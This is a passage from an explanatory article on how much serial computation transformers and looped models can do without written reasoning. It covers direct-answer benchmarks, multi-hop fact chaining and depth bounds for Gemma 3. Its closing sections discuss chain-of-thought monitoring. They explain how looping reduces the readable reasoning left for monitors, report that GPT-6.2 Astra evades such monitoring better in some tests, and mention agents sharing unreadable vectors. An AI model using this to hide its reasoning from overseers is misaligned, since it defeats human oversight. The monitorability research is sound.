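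On chess, DART raised peak accuracy to 84.8%, but accuracy still fell to 11.1% after 50 iterations. On Sudoku, networks trained on puzzles with 20% of the cells hidden were tested on puzzles with half the cells hidden. They solved about 38% with DART and 32% with ordinary training. Doubling the total depth from 42 to 84 layers added at most one percentage point with either method, so the Sudoku failures probably have a cause other than too few iterations.

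### Mazes that are different but no larger

A network that solves mazes much larger than those it trained on may not have learned a general method. Knutson and colleagues found that Bansal and colleagues' maze network, run for 3,000 iterations, solved all 100 of the 99 × 99 mazes they tested. In all of these mazes, as in training, the starting point was a dead end. When the start could have more than one open neighbour, accuracy on 9 × 9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, and more iterations did not help. Accuracy also fell sharply on mazes with loops.

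Much of this behaviour resembles dead-end filling, a method that repeatedly blocks dead ends until only the path from start to finish remains. The network's output matched this method's on 98.8% of 143,000 mazes. Dead-end filling cannot remove loops, which explains why the network failed on mazes that contain them. But dead-end filling works from any starting point and the network did not, so the network had learned only an approximation of the method. Including a small share of mazes with loops in the training data greatly improved accuracy on such mazes but did not improve transfer to larger mazes.

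### When more depth is enough

The 512-bit strings and Chen's longer paths required extra depth because information could not reach the output without it. Extra depth was not sufficient for paths of 10 edges in the narrower model or for mazes with a different kind of starting point. In both cases the network had enough iterations, and success depended on width or training data. Removing a limit on depth therefore makes some transfer possible, but the model must still learn a step that works on the harder instances.

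A model can sometimes solve harder problems than those it trained on without looping. Chen trained models to evaluate nested true-or-false expressions, then tested them on expressions nested more deeply than any in training. A fixed-depth transformer scored 97%, compared with 95% for a looped model with less than a sixth as many parameters.

Nearly all this evidence comes from small networks, each trained on one kind of puzzle. The maze network has 0.78 million parameters. The puzzles have fixed rules and easily checked answers, which is often not true of the hard tasks that motivate easy-to-hard generalization.

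Viakhirev and colleagues also examined a much larger model, Huginn-3.5B, a language model with 3.5 billion parameters that repeats a block of layers. Its internal state did not settle for any of the 2,585 tokens they measured. On a test of carrying in addition, accuracy was 69% with 8 iterations and 0% with 32 or more. They then trained a small set of extra weights to keep later states close to the state after 8 iterations. With these weights, accuracy at copying digits was 100% after 128 iterations. None of the changes they tried made the model solve harder problems by running longer.

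## Tests of large language models with and without written reasoning

Researchers testing a finished language model can't choose its depth or training data, as they can when they train a small network. They can change only the questions and whether the model may write before it answers. They usually ask questions that need more and more steps, and compare the model's direct answers with its answers after written reasoning. If limited depth causes the failures, direct answers should become less accurate as the number of steps grows, while answers after written reasoning should stay accurate. Language models often show this pattern, but unreliable steps, missing knowledge and poor training can also produce it.

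### Making a model answer directly

Comparing a model with and without written reasoning is valid only if the model writes no steps when it is meant to answer directly. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) found that in 16 of 20 published comparisons, nothing stopped the model from reasoning in writing before its "direct" answer. They tested 29 open-weight models in three ways: asking for step-by-step reasoning, asking for the final answer alone, and forcing an answer by writing its opening words and cutting the model off after 16 more tokens.

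When asked for the answer alone, the models wrote more than 16 tokens on 43% of the maths questions, and about two thirds of these long replies contained a reasoning step. On competition maths, written reasoning raised the score of Qwen4-Max, a commercial model tested with its reasoning mode off, by 2.7 percentage points compared with asking for only the answer, and by 16.0 points compared with forcing the model to give only the answer. Models also wrote more on harder questions, so merely asking for the answer understates the benefit of written reasoning where a depth limit should show most clearly.

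One drawback of forcing an answer is that the model must continue a reply someone else began, and one of the 29 models answered in an unusual way when this was done. Direct answers are also becoming harder to get. Ariel and colleagues note that the flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off.

### Accuracy as the number of steps grows

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (August 2026) compares direct answers with answers given after written reasoning on five benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH, MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), ARC-Challenge (school science) and HumanEval (short Python functions). The models are Qwen-2.5-7B (28 layers), Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) and Qwen-2.5-32B (64 layers). Direct answers had a limit of 32 tokens on most benchmarks, 64 on MATH and 256 on HumanEval, while written reasoning had a limit of 2,048. The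 table shows accuracy for direct answers first, then for written reasoning.

| Benchmark | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 23% → 91% | 14% → 74% | 40% → 94% |
| MATH | 17% → 84% | 5% → 63% | 32% → 87% |
| MMLU | 74% → 79% | 69% → 71% | 82% → 84% |
| ARC-Challenge | 91% → 91% | 82% → 86% | 95% → 95% |
| HumanEval | 74% → 46% | 52% → 61% | 62% → 85% |

Written reasoning helped greatly in mathematics but hardly at all on exam and science questions. On HumanEval, it helped the largest model and hurt the smallest, and the paper does not explain why.

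The paper also sorts the questions by number of steps. It counts calculations for GSM8K and uses the number of equations as a rough substitute for MATH. These are the results for Qwen-2.5-32B:

| Steps | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, written | MATH, direct | MATH, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 98% | 46% | 88% |
| 2–3 | 54% | 95% | 31% | 88% |
| 4–6 | 18% | 92% | 22% | 85% |
| 7 or more | 7% | 93% | 15% | 83% |

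Accuracy fell sharply with more steps when the model answered directly, but barely fell when it wrote out its reasoning. However, the model's direct answers were also wrong on 46% of the GSM8K problems that need a single calculation, for which 64 layers should be enough. If each step were right 54% of the time, independently of the others, the model would solve only 5% of five-step problems, fewer than the 18% observed. Unreliable steps are therefore enough to explain the decline. The cap on length may have added to it, because a model that starts to explain its answer runs out of tokens, and Ariel and colleagues found that models start explaining more often on harder questions. The row for 7 or more steps includes only 14 GSM8K problems.

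The paper repeated the GSM8K test with new names and numbers in the same problems, and the gains from written reasoning stayed between 60 and 65 points. The models are therefore unlikely to have gained mainly by recalling exact answers, though they may still have learned the problem types.

The link to the theory is weak. The paper starts from Chen, Peng and Wu's bound on *Hdp*, the number of bits that attention delivers to each position. At 16 bits, *Hdp* is 57,344 for the smallest model and 81,920 for the largest. As noted earlier, the bound applies only to impossibly long prompts, at least about 10 to the power 10³⁴ tokens for these models. Storing the numbers in 8 bits would halve *Hdp*, but the prompts would still have to be impossibly long. *Hdp* also ranks the three models incorrectly, since Llama-3.1-8B has a higher value than Qwen-2.5-7B but gave worse direct answers in mathematics.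 The paper states that the bound serves only as motivation.

The paper still labels GSM8K and MATH "P-complete", and MMLU and ARC-Challenge "TC⁰". These classes describe how the required computation grows with input length, so they don't apply to GSM8K problems, which have at most about eight steps. The paper reports a correlation of 0.66 between depth and the benefit of written reasoning, but the 15 model-benchmark pairs behind it have only two depth values. It also reports that HumanEval scores decline with depth, but those scores average 15.9%, the overall score before the paper corrected a grading error. The corrected score is 62.2%.

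### Chains of facts

Another kind of test uses questions that chain several facts, such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. The model has to recall the age before it can identify the element. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, built a set of such questions and reported the results in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026). He required models to answer immediately, without a written chain of thought, which is what "latent" and "no-CoT" mean in the title.

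| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model did much better than guessing on questions involving four facts. Whether the steps had to be done in sequence affected accuracy more than the number of facts did. Gemini 3 Pro was right 89% of the time when it had to add two recalled numbers, which it can look up in parallel. When it also had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum, its accuracy fell to 36%. The same extra lookup reduced Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 86% to 7%.

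Greenblatt's next experiment suggests that these failures come from difficulty recalling facts from the weights one after another, rather than from a lack of depth. He put tables of all the needed facts into the prompt, so the model only had to match strings. With the question and tables repeated, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered all the two-step and three-step questions and more than 75% of the four-step questions. Its layers can therefore carry out four dependent lookups. Training may have stored the second fact only in early layers, as Kohli and colleagues suggested for standard transformers.

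The type of fact also matters. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training, since a model could answer those by association. The best models could combine facts about 80% of the time when the intermediate answer was a country, but only 5% of the time when it was a year. Both kinds of question need two lookups, so the number of steps cannot explain the difference. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports that models can sometimes recall a later fact without first working through the earlier ones, so the number of facts does not always equal the number of serial steps.

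Controlled training experiments give further evidence that these failures are not simply due to too few layers. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports on models that were taught invented facts, so that they could not have memorized the combined answers. Models including GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts, but with the same number of layers they could combine an invented fact with one they already knew. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes models trained from scratch on up to a trillion tokens, all of which could recall a person's birth year almost perfectly. When they first had to work out whose birth year to recall, most did little better than guessing, and only transformers with 8 billion parameters reached about 50%. Two lookups need few layers, so it is more likely that training had not yet taught the models to chain them.

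### Results for GPT-6 Astra

The newest models can chain more facts than earlier ones. In 2026, Subramani wrote 24 new puzzles, which no model could have seen in training, and used them to compare OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's records showed no reasoning tokens for any answer. One series starts from a city whose airport is named after an inventor. The models had to count the letters in the inventor's surname and then name the element with that atomic number. Each version of the puzzle describes the city less directly than the last.

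| Description of the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

The version in the last row adds one well-known fact, and Astra's accuracy drops from 62% to 20%. Missing knowledge is unlikely to explain such a drop, so this is better evidence than most for a limit on the number of steps in one forward pass. However, the test covers only one question, with 20 to 50 attempts per version. Subramani suspects that Astra does better than Sol because it repeats some of its layers, which would let it look up stored facts more than once. Raschka also discusses this design.

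A broader measure for comparing models is the time horizon, which is how long people take on tasks that a model completes successfully half the time. In December 2025, Greenblatt estimated a horizon of about 3.5 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on maths problems without written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) extends the measurement to 37 benchmarks. It reports a horizon of 3 minutes for GPT-5.5 and suggests 15 to 40 minutes for Astra, though the Astra figure depends heavily on assumptions. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, so there were too few hard tasks to find the point at which it fails half the time. A curve fitted to the 31 short-answer benchmarks gives 2.5 hours, but the estimate falls to 19 minutes when the team adds ten imaginary benchmarks of 2 to 96 hours and assumes that Astra would fail all of them.

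The scores on individual benchmarks are more informative:

| Benchmark, without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of up to 10 lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual reasoning puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Computing a hash | 4% | 20% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (arithmetic grid puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

Ten lookups take 5 layers in the doubling construction described earlier, or 11 if the order of the prompt prevents doubling. The results on this benchmark therefore do not show that GPT-5.5 made errors because it had too few layers, or that Astra got a perfect score because it is unusually deep.

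A time horizon measures how long people take to do tasks that a model can do. It does not measure serial depth, because people spend some of that time reading, remembering and trying out alternatives, which a model can do in parallel. Subramani points out that anyone who knew the facts would need less than two minutes to answer the puzzles that Astra fails, far less than the half-hour time horizon that the UK AI Security Institute estimated for Astra on maths, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*.

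Filler tokens do not lengthen the longest chain of operations, so any problem that a model solves only with their help was already within reach of its depth. Counting from 1 to 500 after the question raised Astra's accuracy on competition maths by 12 points. In Greenblatt's tests, counting to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-fact questions from 18% to 34%. At least that share of the failures had a cause other than too few layers. Filler tokens do not always help, however. On a numerical test of strategic scheming, counting to 10 reduced Astra's accuracy by 14 points.

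A depth limit also cannot easily explain why the accuracy of a model's direct answers depends on the language of the question. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports that, before writing any reasoning, models solve about 20% of school-level maths problems in languages such as French and Chinese but do much worse in Swahili. The arithmetic is the same in each language, although understanding a less familiar one may use up some layers.

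None of these tests can fully separate the effects of limited depth from those of poor training, because nobody can add layers to a trained model without changing what it has learned. Tables in the prompt do remove the need for stored knowledge, and new questions rule out memorized answers.

### Multiplication

Multiplying long numbers was an early example of a task that language models failed at. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time, and that its accuracy fell towards zero as the numbers got longer. They argued that transformers match fragments of calculations from their training data instead of learning a general procedure.

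Multiplication is in TC⁰, so fixed depth does not rule it out in principle. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) trained GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model, to write out every step, then gradually removed the steps from the training examples. The model could then multiply nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy while writing only the answer. When trained on answers alone, it could not get beyond four digits. It still did not do all the work in one forward pass, because the answer has up to 18 digits and each takes a pass. By 2026, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 100% on the arithmetic benchmark in the time-horizon tests. The 2023 results therefore reflect how models were trained at the time, not a lasting limit of transformers.

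### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reported that models that reason at length could not solve large puzzles. Such models should be able to solve them if written reasoning removes the depth limit. The Apple team tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom.

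On every puzzle, accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. Near that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had tokens left. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi did not help.

Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), written with the AI model Claude Opus. He objected that the longer answers could not fit within the models' limit of 64,000 tokens. A tower of *N* disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, and the models had to list them all. At about ten tokens per move, 15 disks require over 300,000 tokens. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves, models solved the 15-disk puzzle. He also pointed out that the Apple team counted some unsolvable River Crossing puzzles as failures. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, there is no way to get everyone across.

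The second objection is correct, but the first, about the token limit, holds only for the largest towers. Ten disks take 1,023 moves, or roughly 10,000 tokens, which is well within the limit, yet accuracy had already collapsed at about that size. Writing a program to solve the puzzle is also a weaker test than listing the moves, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise that models have seen many times.

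Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. When the River Crossing puzzles had a solution, models succeeded with more than 100 pairs. They still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could give the moves in smaller portions.

Errors that accumulate over a long chain are a better explanation for this collapse than the depth theorems, since even an error rate of 0.1% per move would spoil most attempts at ten disks. The theorems do not predict the collapse because they limit only what a model can compute in a single forward pass, and a model that writes its moves needs to work out only one at a time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) stress the same effect in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, where they argue that small gains in accuracy per step make much longer tasks possible.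 To test execution alone, they gave models the plan and the facts needed to keep a long running total. With written reasoning, GPT-5 carried out more than 1,000 steps in one response.

With error correction, even a weaker model can solve much larger puzzles. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) asked a small model for one move at a time, told it the rule for choosing the move, and took a vote across repeated attempts. Their system solved a tower of 20 disks, which takes over a million moves, without a mistake. This shows that the collapse at ten disks was not a fixed limit on what language models can do with written steps, though the researchers had to divide the task into steps for the model.

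### Why transfer from easy to hard questions can be strong

Hase and colleagues found that training on easy questions gives most of the benefit of training on hard ones, and Sun and colleagues also reported strong transfer. These results are consistent with the argument that a fixed-depth model cannot learn hard instances from easy ones. That argument applies only if no setting of the model's weights solves the hard instances, and neither study used questions of that kind.

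Hase and colleagues measured difficulty in seven ways, including school grade, expert ratings, question length and the number of reasoning steps. Most of these do not track serial depth. A college biology question may be harder than a third-grade one because it needs rarer knowledge, yet take only one or two lookups. The number of steps comes closest, but on GSM8K's multi-step problems the models could write out their reasoning. On the longest of these problems, Qwen-2.5-32B scored 7% without written reasoning and 93% with it. Its success with written reasoning shows that a model can write a longer chain than those in its training examples, which the theorems allow.

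Sun and colleagues trained a model to judge solutions to problems from levels 1 to 3 of the MATH benchmark, then used its judgements to select or improve another model's solutions at levels 4 and 5, the two highest. That model wrote its solutions in full, and the judge could read each step. A level-5 problem may need an unusual idea, but checking one line of its solution doesn't necessarily take a longer computation than checking a line at level 2. Kordi and colleagues found almost no correlation on MATH between the number of steps and how hard models find a problem, so the levels are probably a poor measure of depth.

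The models can thus compute answers to the hard questions in both studies, either in a few steps or with the help of written reasoning. A single forward pass also has room for many more than a few sequential operations. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds of 4,490 to 11,662 for the Gemma 3 models, although these bounds don't show that a model can use all of that depth. If the weights already contain most of a solution, as Hase and colleagues suspect, easy examples only need to elicit it.

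A study that tested models at their depth limit would need hard questions of known serial depth, and would have to make the models answer without written reasoning. Circuit evaluation would be suitable because it has no known shortcut. Researchers could train a model on circuits with 5 levels and test it on circuits with 300, keeping the number of gates the same. If the model's direct answers stayed accurate on the deeper circuits, it would have found a shortcut that theorists do not expect to exist. If direct answers failed but answers with written reasoning succeeded, and a deeper model trained on the same data did better, limited depth would be the most likely cause of the failure.

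## How much serial depth deployed models have

A test on circuits with 300 levels is informative only if 300 levels are too many for one forward pass, so researchers need to estimate how much serial computation a pass allows. Counting layers gives only a rough estimate, because a layer in one design may contain many more sequential operations than a layer in another. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead measure the longest sequence of elementary operations a model can do between one human-readable output and the next, which they call its opaque serial depth. Anyone can calculate an upper bound on this depth for a model whose design is public. For GPT-6 Astra, which reportedly repeats some of its layers, OpenAI has offered only a rough comparison with GPT-4.

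### Counting operations between readable outputs

The count uses circuits whose wires carry numbers of a fixed precision instead of single bits. A gate can either combine two numbers by an associative operation, such as addition, multiplication or taking the larger one, or apply a piecewise smooth function to one number. The same rules gave the small network in the first section a depth of 9. An exponential counts as one level, like an addition, although it would take more work in bits. The totals are therefore useful mainly for comparing models with each other. They are not comparable with the earlier estimate of 763 levels for a 40-layer transformer, which assumed gates with any number of inputs.

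A model's depth is the smallest depth of any circuit that computes the same function and whose size is polynomial in the model's parameter count. The size limit rules out giant lookup tables. Nobody can search through all the permitted circuits, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure the depth of the one that follows the model's own design, which gives an upper bound on the model's depth.

The result also depends on which outputs count as readable. For an ordinary language model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat every token as readable, so the depth count restarts at each token. This choice can affect the result more than any other factor. If a model had a bound of 4,490 per token and people could not read its chain of thought, a chain of 1,000 tokens would raise the bound to about 4.5 million.

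Readability has no formal definition, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two kinds of evidence for it. One is whether an observer can answer questions about the computation from the output alone, such as whether someone had altered the prompt. The other is how training shaped the output. Text that a model learned to write by imitating people probably keeps its human meaning, but training that rewards only correct answers can weaken that meaning. Researchers can check by paraphrasing the chain of thought. If the model relied on a meaning that people cannot see, the paraphrase would probably remove it and the model would do worse. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect the chains of thought of current reasoning models to be readable, but warn that much more reinforcement learning could change this.

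### The bounds for Gemma 3

Gemma 3 is a family of open-weight language models from Google. The smallest of the four models that Brown-Cohen and colleagues analysed has 1 billion parameters, 26 layers and vectors of 1,152 numbers. In 22 of its layers, attention covers only the last 512 tokens, and in the other four it covers the whole text. Adding up 1,152 numbers in pairs takes 11 levels, and adding over 512 positions takes 9. Each of the 22 layers then has this depth:

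| Part of the layer | Levels |
|---|---|
| Attention | 71 |
| Feed-forward network | 28 |
| Four normalizations, which rescale the vector | 68 |
| Two additions that merge results into the vector | 2 |
| Total | 169 |

Attention includes another 14 levels of normalization, so rescaling accounts for almost half of the layer's depth.

A layer that covers the whole text has 151 + 2 log₂ *T* levels for a text of *T* tokens, or 181 at the maximum of 32,768 tokens. The model has 4 of these layers and 22 others with 169 levels each, so all 26 layers together have 22 × 169 + 4 × 181 = 4,442 levels. Turning tokens into vectors at the start and vectors into a prediction at the end adds another 48, for a total of 4,490.

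| Model | Layers | Bound for *T* tokens | Bound at maximum length | Share that depends on length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 log₂ *T* | 4,490 | 2.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 log₂ *T* | 6,206 | 2.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 log₂ *T* | 8,754 | 3.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T* | 11,662 | 2.9% |

Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 levels to the 1B model and 20 to the 27B model. Extra parameters also add little depth unless they come with extra layers. The 27B model has 27 times as many parameters as the 1B model but only 2.6 times the depth. Its layers average 187 levels, only slightly more than the 171 in the 1B model.

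A bound of 4,490 levels does not mean that the model can take 4,490 steps of reasoning. Attention fetches information from other positions once per layer, so the 1B model can make at most 26 successive fetches that each depend on the one before. The failures to chain two facts also suggest that training may not have taught the model to use all its depth. The true depth may also be lower than the bound, because a shallower circuit might compute the same function.

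The bound implies that the 1B model cannot do a task in one forward pass if every polynomial-size circuit for the task has more than 4,490 levels. However, nobody knows how to prove that any particular task of practical size needs that many levels.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that calculates a bound from a model's code in seconds. Its bounds are about 28% higher than the ones they worked out by hand, because it misses some ways to merge operations. For example, adding six products and then a constant takes 5 levels, but including the constant in the same sum takes only 4. The 27B model's bound is 2.6 times the 1B model's with either method, so the choice of method seems to affect comparisons between models less than it affects the bounds themselves.

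They also used the program to study a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many feed-forward networks. The model, which has 11 billion parameters active per token, had a bound on serial depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B by the same method. They conclude that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower than ordinary ones. But much of this difference arises because the model has 28 layers and Gemma has 48, and a developer could give a mixture-of-experts model more layers.

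### Growth in other designs

The table shows how the bound grows for a model with *L* layers, vectors of *D* numbers, a text of *T* tokens and *C* steps of reasoning. The example omits constant factors and uses *L* = 40, *D* = 4,096, *T* = 16,384 and *C* = 1,000.

| Design | Growth of the bound | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | *L*(log *T* + log *D*) | 1,040 |
| Network with recurrent layers | (*L* + *T*) log *D* | about 197,000 |
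| Latent chain of thought | *LC*(log *T* + log *D*) | about 1 million |
| Persistent memory of unreadable vectors | No limit in terms of *L*, *T* and *D* | None |

In a standard transformer, information has to move up a layer each time it moves to a later position, so the number of layers limits how many such moves it can make. In a recurrent layer, information can also move from token to token within the same layer. With a latent chain of thought (the continuous thoughts described earlier), no readable token separates the passes, so their depths add up. With persistent memory, a model can read stored vectors, compute with them and store the results for a later conversation, and each use can add depth.

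The figure for recurrent layers is too high for those in state-space models such as Mamba. A circuit can combine the linear updates of these layers in pairs, so the depth of each layer grows with log *T* instead of *T*.

Text diffusion models, which draft the whole text and revise it repeatedly, have the opaque depth of a single pass if every draft counts as readable. But if the answer changes from "8" in one draft to "7" in the next, a reader may not be able to tell why. Low opaque depth therefore does not guarantee that people can follow the reasoning.

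In a looped transformer, the depth of the repeated block counts once per loop. Running all 26 layers of Gemma 3 1B twice would raise its bound to 8,932, about the same as the 12B model's. A few loops therefore raise the bound about as much as using a moderately deeper model, but hundreds of loops would raise it above that of any model in the family.

### Recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra

On September 1, 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved Astra's performance but would make models like it reveal less of their thinking. The technique was recurrent depth, which loops a transformer's layers. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) attributes the information to an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development, and explains that looping is commercially appealing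 because it gets more performance from a smaller, cheaper model. *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI uses looping in only part of the model.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied the same day that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". As Hashim points out, Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. He also did not explain how OpenAI measured depth, and OpenAI has never published the number of layers in GPT-4, so Astra's absolute depth can't be worked out from his statement. But if the statement is correct, Astra differs less in depth from GPT-4 than Gemma 3 27B does from Gemma 3 1B, which makes it very unlikely that Astra runs through hundreds of loops before it writes each token.

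The report alarmed safety researchers because they rely on reading chains of thought to detect misbehaviour. Ryan Greenblatt wrote that this might be the worst development for AI safety so far, if the report was true. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. According to Kahn, several experts worried less about Astra than that other companies might copy the technique and use many more loops. OpenAI replied that it had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, and promised more details later.

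Pachocki also said that monitoring was becoming harder for reasons that did not depend on architecture. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published a few days later, Pachocki (2026) gives better pretraining as one reason, because it makes models more capable without written reasoning. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that better pretraining and some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought. It measures pretraining by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) also finds a strong correlation between lower perplexity and ability without written reasoning.

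Astra's improvement without written reasoning could therefore come from more depth or from better use of the same depth, and public evidence does not show how much each contributed.

OpenAI does not appear to have published how many layers or loops GPT-6 Astra or its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, uses. On December 5, 2026, draganover still described GPT-6 Astra as "reportedly" a looped transformer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that the newer model is better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, but this could happen without any change in depth. Comparable figures for Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models do not seem to be public either.

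### Fixed, capped and growing numbers of loops

A model that always runs the same number of loops is still a fixed-depth model, just a deeper one, so the core argument about transfer applies to it with a larger *d*. The argument also applies if the number of loops can vary up to a cap. A model that runs between one and eight loops per token can solve no more in one forward pass than eight loops allow.

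How much extra depth helps depends on the problem. In Merrill and Sabharwal's looped construction, going from 32 to 64 layers in total raises the longest sequence of shuffles the model can track from 4 to 64. Circuit evaluation takes one layer per level, so the same change only raises the limit from 32 levels to 64. If Astra has twice the depth of GPT-4, it may be able to track much longer sequences of events without writing out intermediate steps, but a circuit with a few thousand levels would probably still be far too deep for it.

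If the number of loops can grow with the difficulty of the problem, a model's serial depth has no fixed limit. Training on easy instances can then transfer to hard ones that no fixed-depth model could solve without written steps. For example, the small networks that learned parity on 32-bit strings solved 512-bit strings by running for more iterations. This transfer requires a step that still works after many more loops than in training and a reliable way to decide when to stop. The experiments described earlier often failed on one or the other. There is no public evidence that any leading commercial model works this way, and Pachocki's statement suggests that Astra does not.

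Repeating a model's layers more times on harder problems would help it solve them directly, but would also remove much of the need to write reasoning down, leaving less to inspect. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers use automated systems to read models' reasoning and flag harmful intentions. This works best when a model cannot do a task without writing out its reasoning. For a task that needs 12,000 layers of computation in sequence, a model with 40 layers has to spread the work over at least 300 forward passes, and so writes about 300 tokens that a monitor can read. If the model ran all its layers 20 times per token, 15 passes could be enough, leaving the monitor about 15 tokens.

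Pachocki co-wrote that 2025 paper. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that it asked developers to evaluate and report how well people can monitor their models. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests a way to report depth without revealing a model's design. Each company would publish its models' opaque serial depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's, calculated by the same method, and an outside party would verify the figure. The reports would cover internal prototypes as well as released models, if they are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier.

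Redwood Research acknowledges that depth is an incomplete measure, because AI agents that share internal vectors could communicate in ways people cannot read while adding little depth. It therefore proposes also measuring how much a new design improves a model's ability without written reasoning, compared with how much it improves the model's overall ability. To predict whether a model's ability transfers to harder problems, researchers would also need to know whether a reported depth is a limit or only the depth the model normally uses, because a model without a limit could run more loops on a harder problem.
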